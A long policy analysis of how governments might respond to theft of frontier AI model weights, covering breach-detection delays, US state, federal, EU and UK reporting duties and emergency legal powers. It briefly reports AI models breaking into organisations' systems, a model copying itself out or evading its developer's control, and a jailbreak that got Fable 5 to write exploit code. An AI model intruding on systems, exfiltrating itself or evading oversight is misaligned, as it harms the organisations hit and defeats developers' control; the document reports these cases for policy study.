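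A weight theft would probably take longer to discover than statistics on ordinary breaches suggest. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery in the cases it investigated in 2024. But that figure includes ransomware gangs, who, unlike spies, announce themselves because they want to be paid. In September 2025 Google described a campaign it linked to China, whose targets included American technology companies and law firms. The intruders had stayed in their victims' networks for 393 days on average, and that average covers only the intrusions that somebody eventually found.

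Thefts of industrial designs are a closer match. Hackers were inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 until early 2020, and stole chip designs. Investigators discovered the intrusion while looking into a break-in at an airline. It became public in November 2023, when the newspaper NRC reported it. A breach at Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, took even longer to become public. Intruders had broad access to its network since at least 2000, and an employee noticed in 2004. The Wall Street Journal reported the breach in 2012, when the company was already bankrupt.

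Leading AI developers watch their systems more closely than Nortel did, and they can use AI to help. Still, Anthropic didn't discover that Claude had entered real organisations' systems three times until it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure in July, even though the evidence was already in those records.

Someone outside the company might detect a theft first. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful model with an insider's help, and suggests that American intelligence might learn of the plan from intercepted communications. It also proposes regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline run by people who understand AI, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. The paper focuses mostly on prevention, because the government has few options once the weights are stolen.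 A mandate imposed after a theft would protect only later models.

### The breach that OpenAI did not announce

The 2023 break-in at OpenAI shows that a developer may not report a breach to the government or the public when disclosure is voluntary. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but they did not tell the FBI or the public.

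The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, about fifteen months after that meeting. According to its sources, the executives stayed silent because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The company also saw no threat to national security, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Both reasons were defensible, and the first matches how American law works. State breach laws generally require a company to notify people whose personal data it has lost, and neither a company's research nor its model weights are personal data. The second reason depended on OpenAI's own judgement of who had attacked it, which no outsider checked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after the breach arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing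 its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the reasons were political, which the company denied.

A theft of weights would be far more serious than this breach, and executives would find it harder to call it a private matter. But the case still shows that a breach can stay out of the press for over a year even when hundreds of people know about it.

### What the states require

Three states now have reporting laws for frontier developers, and none of them clearly covers a theft that hurts nobody.

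California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Weight theft counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". SB 53 therefore would not require a developer to report that a foreign state had copied a model and was quietly using it for research.

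Legislators added the injury test late. In July 2025 the bill still covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any copying of them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Amendments in September narrowed some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Another advantage of the July wording was that a developer would have had to report once it knew that an intruder had reached the weights, without first establishing whether any files had been taken.

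Business groups had objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and that hackers might steal the confidential risk summaries developers must send the state. The second worry is fair for a file that describes a company's weaknesses, but it applies less to a short notice that a theft has occurred, from which the thief would learn very little.

New York took the same path. Its original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release" and similar events involving weights. An incident qualified without injury if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as the theft of a model with dangerous abilities probably would. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite with legislators. The replacement, the New York State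 Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's injury test and gives developers 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois defines a reportable incident identically.

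Even a reportable theft might not become public. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, and each state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), the three laws also do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. This matters for weight theft because, without good logs, nobody may be able to tell what was taken.

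Even where a company has no duty to report a theft, SB 53 can protect some employees who do. It forbids retaliation against staff who manage catastrophic risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores its model, so a security engineer who believed that a stolen model could help make a biological weapon might be protected. The section doesn't mention disclosures to journalists. A developer may be free to say nothing about a theft, but a misleading denial would be legally risky because the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

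SB 53 might cover a model that copied itself out even where it would not cover a human thief. The law separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which can mean more than $1 billion in lost property, including intangible property, when a model acts without supervision or evades its developer's control. A court would have to decide whether copying weights amounts to "loss" when the owner still has them.

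Some of the people responsible for these laws now want to broaden them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the July intrusion at Hugging Face fell outside SB 53, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called that a mistake. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable even without harm, because a government learns little from a report of a disaster it can already see. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Legislators would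 still have to decide whether to drop the injury test.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter reporting duty. Before releasing a model, a developer would write an argument that the model does not endanger national security. Any event that weakened that argument, including a near-miss, would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a federal agency within 24 hours. A theft would qualify if the argument relied on safeguards that a thief can remove. The agency could then order all relevant developers to improve their security, so a confidential report could lead directly to a binding requirement.

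### European, federal and stock-market duties

European law comes closer to covering a harmless theft. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a theft with no such result might not count. But the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 as a way of complying with the act treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The reports are confidential, though Arnold and Llerena note that the act lets European authorities share information with other countries under a confidentiality agreement.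 The Commission could therefore receive a formal report of a theft from an American developer before any American regulator was entitled to one.

The main federal reporting duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. It requires CISA to write a rule requiring reports within 72 hours. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. Companies don't have to report under the act until a final rule takes effect. The draft would cover a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, whether or not it caused injury, and would probably apply to large AI developers as information technology companies. Here too the reports are confidential. The act also generally bars regulators from using a report to take enforcement action against the company that filed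 it, although they may use it when writing rules.

Only the stock-market rule is designed to inform the public. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule already covers Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and will cover Anthropic once it lists its shares.

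A company whose main asset is a model would struggle to argue that the model's theft was immaterial. It might still try, because a spy agency that kept the model to itself would not take any customers, and the company's revenue might not change. NXP, which is listed in New York, said it saw no need to announce the theft of its chip designs because the theft had caused no material damage.

The attorney general can also delay disclosure by telling the commission that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, then 60 more in extraordinary circumstances, and the commission can extend it further. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call records of nearly all its mobile customers, but the Justice Department approved two delays and the company didn't tell the public until 12 July. A separate rule keeps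 classified information out of securities filings. The government can't simply classify what a private company finds in its own logs, but if the NSA discovered the theft, its evidence would be secret from the start.

| Duty | Covers a theft that injures nobody? | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No; anonymised yearly totals |
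| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No; anonymised yearly totals |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for companies that follow the code | 5 days for a first report | No |
| CIRCIA, as drafted | Probably | 72 hours | No |
| Stock-market rule | If material to investors | 4 business days after that decision | Yes, unless delayed or classified |

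### Four ways it could happen

The public's experience of a theft would depend heavily on what the thief did afterwards.

| Theft | Who would know, and when | Harm people would see | Whom they would blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found late, kept classified | Intelligence agencies, a few executives and some members of Congress, perhaps a year or more later | None | Nobody |
| Publicly attributed to a state | Everyone, once the government chose to announce it | Little or none | The foreign state, then the developer |
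| Weights posted online | Everyone, within hours or days | Scattered misuse over months | The developer |
| Stolen model used against hospitals or a grid | Everyone would know of the attack at once; the link to the model might take months or never come | Cancelled operations or lost power | The attackers and the hospital or utility; the developer only if the link emerged |

If a capable state is the thief, the classified case is probably the most likely. Suppose an American agency finds the weights on a foreign server eighteen months after the theft. Announcing the discovery would reveal how the agency found them, and the theft would seem less urgent if open models had caught up by then. Officials would more likely offer the developer quiet help, similar to the voluntary partnerships in the June memorandum. A leak could change that, as it did in 1999, when the press reported the suspected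 loss of the W88 warhead design after years of secret investigation.

If the government blamed a foreign state for the theft, Congress would certainly react, and the security reviews of December 2026 would give it grounds to scrutinize the developer's conduct as well as the thief's. But the public would have only officials' word that anything had happened. A regulator with a statute to rely on might still impose a duty on the victim, as the FCC did after Salt Typhoon. Without such a statute, hearings, sanctions and an amendment to a pending bill are more likely.

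If the thief posted the weights online, the theft would certainly become public. Anyone could download the files, remove the model's refusals and demonstrate the results to a journalist. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. Two senators wrote to Meta that June asking how it had assessed the risk, and in July Meta released the next version for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's older models, with no significant regulatory consequences. Those models could do little damage, but a leak of a leading 2026 model that finds unknown software flaws would cause real alarm. A state that stole such a model would want to keep it to itself, so a public leak is more likely to come from an activist, a criminal or an angry employee.

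If attackers used a stolen model against hospitals, the government might impose new rules on the health sector rather than on AI developers. In February 2024, criminals crippled Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States, and disrupted pharmacies and hospitals for weeks. The health department responded by proposing stricter security rules for organisations that hold health data. It would also be hard to trace an attack to a stolen model. A developer can check whether the attackers used its own service. If they did not, they might have used stolen weights or, equally, an open model of similar ability.

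Researchers identified the NSA's tools in the WannaCry attack almost immediately because the Shadow Brokers had already published them. If a model were stolen secretly, only the thief's organisation and the developer would have a copy to compare with the one used in an attack, and the developer would have little reason to volunteer the connection. SB 53 would require the developer to report the theft if it had led to injury, but the 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers that it did.

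### How the chances multiply

People who expect a weight theft to produce a mandate usually imagine a theft that is public and harmful. Some invented numbers illustrate how much that assumption matters, though other values would be just as easy to defend.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone on the American side detects a given theft within a year. If they do, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the public hears of it. If the public hears, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of visible harm that investigators trace to the stolen model. And suppose that when all this has happened, the government imposes an emergency mandate 60 per cent of the time. The chance of a mandate from any one theft is then

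0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.03,

or 3 per cent. Someone who imagined only the worst case would have said 60.

This is too strict, since Salt Typhoon led to a mandate without visible harm. If the chance of a mandate is 10 per cent after a theft that is public but harmless, and 5 per cent after one that officials know about and keep secret, these cases add 2 and 1.25 percentage points, bringing the total to about 6 per cent. With five independent thefts, the chance that at least one led to a mandate would be about 28 per cent, but real thefts would not be independent, because the same government would be responding to all of them.

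If the chance that the public hears of a detected theft were 90 per cent instead of 50, the total would rise from 6 to about 9 per cent. Most of the reporting duties above would not have this effect, because the information goes to an office that keeps it confidential.

These figures could also be too low because a serious attack might lead investigators to a theft that nobody had noticed. Harmful thefts are therefore more likely than others to be discovered.

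### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the best-known fictional weight theft. An American company called OpenBrain has built Agent-2, a model that greatly speeds up AI research. The president considers taking stronger control of the company but settles for tougher security terms in its defence contract. These come too late to stop Chinese spies from copying the weights in early 2027. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic detects the unusual transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese AI project in retaliation.

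The theft in the story is detected faster than the breaches at NXP and Nortel were. That speed is optimistic but not absurd, because the spies take the weights in a hurry and a sudden bulk transfer is easier to spot than a slow one. Detection would take longer with a more patient thief or a less watchful victim.

The scenario's government response fits the American record less well, because it does not depend on public anger. The White House acts on what OpenBrain tells it and intervenes only at that company. Putting government staff into OpenBrain's security team could protect the next model better than many published rules would. But it would leave OpenBrain's American competitors as exposed as before, and the scenario does not explain what law would oblige OpenBrain to accept the staff. If OpenBrain agreed in order to keep its government contract, the arrangement would be a condition of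 selling to the government rather than a mandate.

The scenario is fiction, so it shows only what some well-informed forecasters expected. But the Commerce Department's June letter restricting Anthropic's models, which followed no known attack, makes a response without public pressure more plausible than the Metcalf and pipeline cases suggest. Officials who already regard a model as a matter of national security may act against its developer before the public is frightened.

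## Which legal powers could impose security rules quickly

To impose security rules on AI developers within days of a theft, the government would need a statute already in force, as the TSA had when the Colonial Pipeline shut down. No federal agency has a comparable power over AI developers, so the government would have to stretch a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as controlling exports, supplying the armed forces or punishing foreign enemies.

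### The gap in federal authority

Naming AI developers "critical infrastructure" would not give any agency the power to order better security. Large developers arguably have the status already, because information technology is one of the 16 critical sectors the government recognises. The status brings threat briefings, a place on an industry council and offers of help from CISA. Pipelines had it for years while the TSA only advised their operators. A 2013 executive order told DHS to list the infrastructure whose failure in a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but it excluded commercial information technology products, and companies on the list got extra help rather than duties. The status might matter more in court, because the Defense Production Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as part of national defence.

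CISA's "binding operational directives" and "emergency directives" bind only civilian federal agencies, unlike the similar-sounding directives that the TSA sends to pipeline operators. After the SolarWinds hack, CISA could order those agencies to disconnect the compromised software, but it could only advise private companies running it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for new directives within 30 days for the government's own civilian systems.

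The Federal Trade Commission has authority over companies in almost every industry. It has used its power over unfair business practices against companies that protected customers' data poorly, usually through settlements that require a security programme for 20 years. But it must show actual or likely injury to consumers, and the theft of a model harms the model's owner first. Its cases also take years, and some fail. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce.

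California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer chooses the level of protection, and no state official can raise it after a theft.

### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was the administration's main attempt to deal with models that are good at hacking. It directed the government to design a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the NSA would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier version set this period at 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). Chatham House's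 *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the cut to lobbying.

The order sets no requirements for developers' own security. It calls for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders, but only for models that companies hand over to the government. That precaution is sensible because the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The report also notes that the framework will have gaps if important developers decline to take part.

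Section 3 of the order includes a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. The disclaimer does not promise that the government won't block a release, though many readers took it that way. Section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

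### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the Amazon finding did not show that Fable 5 had given anyone a new ability.

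On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of two Anthropic models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

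Commerce normally uses such letters much more narrowly. It has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are private and often come before a public rule. In August 2022, for example, Commerce told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and in October Commerce published industry-wide controls.

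The law firm Mayer Brown describes the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

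On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick exempted a list of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), said that appropriate safeguards were in place. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with stronger filters, which most customers used. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to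 Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the controls.

Lutnick wrote that, under the terms of the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

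These terms make the episode more like an emergency security mandate than the shutdown alone did. Commerce took a company's best products off the market, let them return in exchange for promises, and kept the means to enforce those promises. But the promises were mainly about customers misusing a running model. In its account, Anthropic offers the government early access to models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research, but does not mention protecting weights. A promise to fix "security risks" might cover weights, though nobody seems to have read it that way.

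### Whether the letter was lawful

Three days after the letter, before its text was public, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the legal basis was plausible. Export law covers "technology" as well as physical goods, and the term includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's answer might count as technology if it helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

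This theory applies much better to some of the model's answers than to all use of the model, because most people who ask Fable 5 a question receive nothing that any export rule controls. Rozenshtein recognised that justifying a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

The essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, published by the Harvard Law Review, argues that Commerce probably exceeded its authority. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule does not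 cover finished software programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code.

Commerce's earlier practice also counts against it. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as something other than an export and were still on the department's website in June. In January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a limited set of countries, while the letter also covered Canadians and Britons.

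Another difficulty is that the 2018 act allows interim controls, including by letter, on emerging technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable 5. A court might still hesitate to intervene, because Congress exempted export controls from notice and comment and from the usual statute for challenging agency decisions. A company would have to argue that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder to prove than an ordinary procedural error.

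The critics have the better argument about remote access, but it would matter much less after a weight theft because the government would then want to control the weights themselves. The two legal essays largely agree that export law could cover weights. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for it, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Commerce would still have to show that weights meet the legal definition, which it did not attempt in the June letter, but this is a smaller problem than the one it faced over remote access.

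### What an export licence could require

The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence, and a company that breaks them violates export law. Licences that let foreign employees handle controlled technology commonly require a written plan for who may see it and how the company will prevent access by anyone else. Commerce could therefore use a licence requirement for model weights to impose security rules.

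The Commerce Department might send letters to every frontier developer in the week after a theft, telling each company that it needed a licence to store the weights of its best models abroad or to let foreign nationals handle them. Most leading developers would have to apply, because they employ many foreign researchers and use data centres in several countries. The department could then grant licences only to companies that logged every access to the weights, required two people to approve any copy, and let outside experts test their defences.

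The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration, shows how export controls could impose security standards on a whole industry. It created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, except models whose weights anyone could download. Companies that wanted standing approval to run large data centres abroad had to meet security standards for their computers, buildings and staff. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation".

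The Harvard essay treats the rule as repealed, but Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it, and Reddie also describes category 4E091 as unenforced. If the category is still in the regulations, the government could revive it with little more than an announcement. Even if it has been removed, Commerce could use its text as a draft. Mayer Brown also mentions a temporary category that Commerce keeps for new technologies, which would let it publish one threshold for all developers instead of writing to each.

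Export law leaves a large gap as a source of security rules because it covers only transfers abroad and to foreign nationals. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and let only citizens and permanent residents handle them would need no licence, however badly it guarded them. A Chinese agency could steal the weights from such a company without Commerce ever having had the power to regulate its security. Avoiding the rule this way would also seriously handicap the company. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and in the long run make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

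### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept national defence orders and fill them before others. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials and services for national defence. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

The act is much better suited to making companies supply things than to telling them how to run their own computers. Officials might write strict security terms into a priority order for an AI service, but the regulations let a company refuse an order for a service it does not perform. Anthropic sells access to its models, not the service of guarding its own weights. A president could try to use the power to allocate services and facilities on whatever conditions national defence requires, for instance by giving scarce computing power only to developers with good security, but no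 court has considered such a use. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, but he wanted fewer restrictions on how the military could use Claude, which is closer to the act's purpose of securing supplies.

The government has already used another part of the act, which lets it collect information about industries important to defence. In Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, President Biden told Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful models to report what physical and cyber protections they used and who possessed the weights. The first reports were due within 90 days. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

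A new president could revive that duty in a few weeks. The government would learn which companies were most vulnerable to theft, and the duty would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than an order to install particular defences. But like the TSA's first pipeline directive, it would require companies to describe their security without requiring them to improve it.

### Emergency economic powers

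The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president act on the day of a theft, but only after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The government may then block property and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Several of these emergencies are already in force, including one over malicious hacking from abroad, so the Treasury could freeze a thief's American assets without a new declaration.

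Using the statute against the developer whose weights were stolen would be much harder. The statute lets the president "direct and compel" certain dealings in property, and a government lawyer might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders give its weights the foreign interest the statute requires. Courts would probably resist that argument, because it would turn a sanctions law into a general power over any American company with a foreign investor.

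Courts have recently become less willing to read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs on them. The statute does at least mention imports, whereas it does not mention cybersecurity standards for American companies.

Congress also barred the president from using the statute to restrict "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Legion made the same argument about Fable 5 and its answers. The argument would be weaker after a theft, because a developer's secret weights look less like a publication than a video app does. No court has decided the point.

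A related 2019 order, Executive Order 13873, could also improve security. It lets Commerce forbid or set conditions on deals involving technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 the department used it to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program. Commerce could use it to stop developers from buying Chinese-made equipment for their data centres. That would remove one route for attackers, but it would not stop an American employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. The Harvard essay also notes that the order was meant for technology entering the country, so it is poorly suited to controlling a model leaving it.

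### Defence contracts

The Defense Department can set security terms for what it buys without a finding of emergency. Contractors that hold sensitive military information must already follow a federal security standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But these requirements protect the government's information, and model weights usually belong to the developer.

Congress began to deal with this in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the department to develop a framework of physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it acquires, and to build them into its contracting rules. The framework must address insiders, supply chains, tampering and theft. Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026 but set no deadline for the finished requirements. After a theft, the department could issue them faster, because procurement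 law lets officials skip the usual 60 days of public comment in urgent circumstances.

A developer can still decline the contract, and the government has lately used its influence as a customer for other purposes. A national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company could switch off or alter an AI system that American forces depend on (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

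The department can also punish a supplier. Earlier in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time an American company had received that designation, according to Chatham House. The dispute was about the military's use of Claude, not weak security. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the designation as probable retaliation for the company's public position. A similar label for a developer that had lost its weights would have a better factual basis, but officials would need to show that they were responding to the theft, and the company's lawyers would cite any earlier dispute as evidence of retaliation.

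### The European Union

European law already imposes security requirements that American officials would have to improvise. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The duty covers American companies that offer such models in Europe, and protecting a model's weights means securing every copy, including those held in the United States.

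The act does not define "adequate", but the code of practice gives some detail. In the version published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company must set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do. The company must then report how its defences meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.

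The code does not expressly require protection against states, but a company whose model would clearly interest China's intelligence services could hardly call them an unexpected threat. Anthropic may have trouble here because its August report excluded both sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. The Commission's AI Office decides whether that satisfies the code.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

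The European Commission's power to order specific security improvements is fairly indirect. *Article 93* lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright, but not with Article 55, which covers cybersecurity. The Commission could request cybersecurity measures to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious, well-supported concern about that risk across the EU. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, and make a company's own promises legally binding. A company that ignores a request can be fined.

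The Commission used these powers quickly once it had them. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Most seem to have been about copyright. In a smaller set, it asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission sent these requests before any weight theft was known.

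The AI Office also formally requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models that summer, after finding the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commission had not ordered either company to change anything, whereas Commerce had shut down Fable 5 three days after its release.

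The investigations may also test a weakness in the act's protection against theft. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers incidents during internal testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that such incidents could still show a failure to assess risks. A spy would probably want a developer's newest model, which may be months from release. If the exclusion applies, the duty to protect weights might begin only after the period when they are most worth stealing. Signatories to the code are expected to protect a model throughout its life, including during development, but signing is voluntary.

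### Britain

British ministers have several powers to give directions to companies, though none was designed for AI developers. These powers matter mostly because Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is headquartered in London.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a secret "national security notice" requiring it to take specified steps, which could include security measures. The minister must consider the steps necessary for national security and proportionate, and a senior judge must approve the notice. This process could be quick. The act defines telecommunications operators broadly enough to cover many online services, possibly including a company that runs a chatbot. But Parliament had communications in mind, and a developer could argue that a server holding an unreleased model does not provide a communications service to anyone.

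The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the purchase of a sensitive company or asset, or impose conditions on it. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers could require a developer to guard its weights better as a condition of a foreign investment, but a theft alone would not let them use this power.

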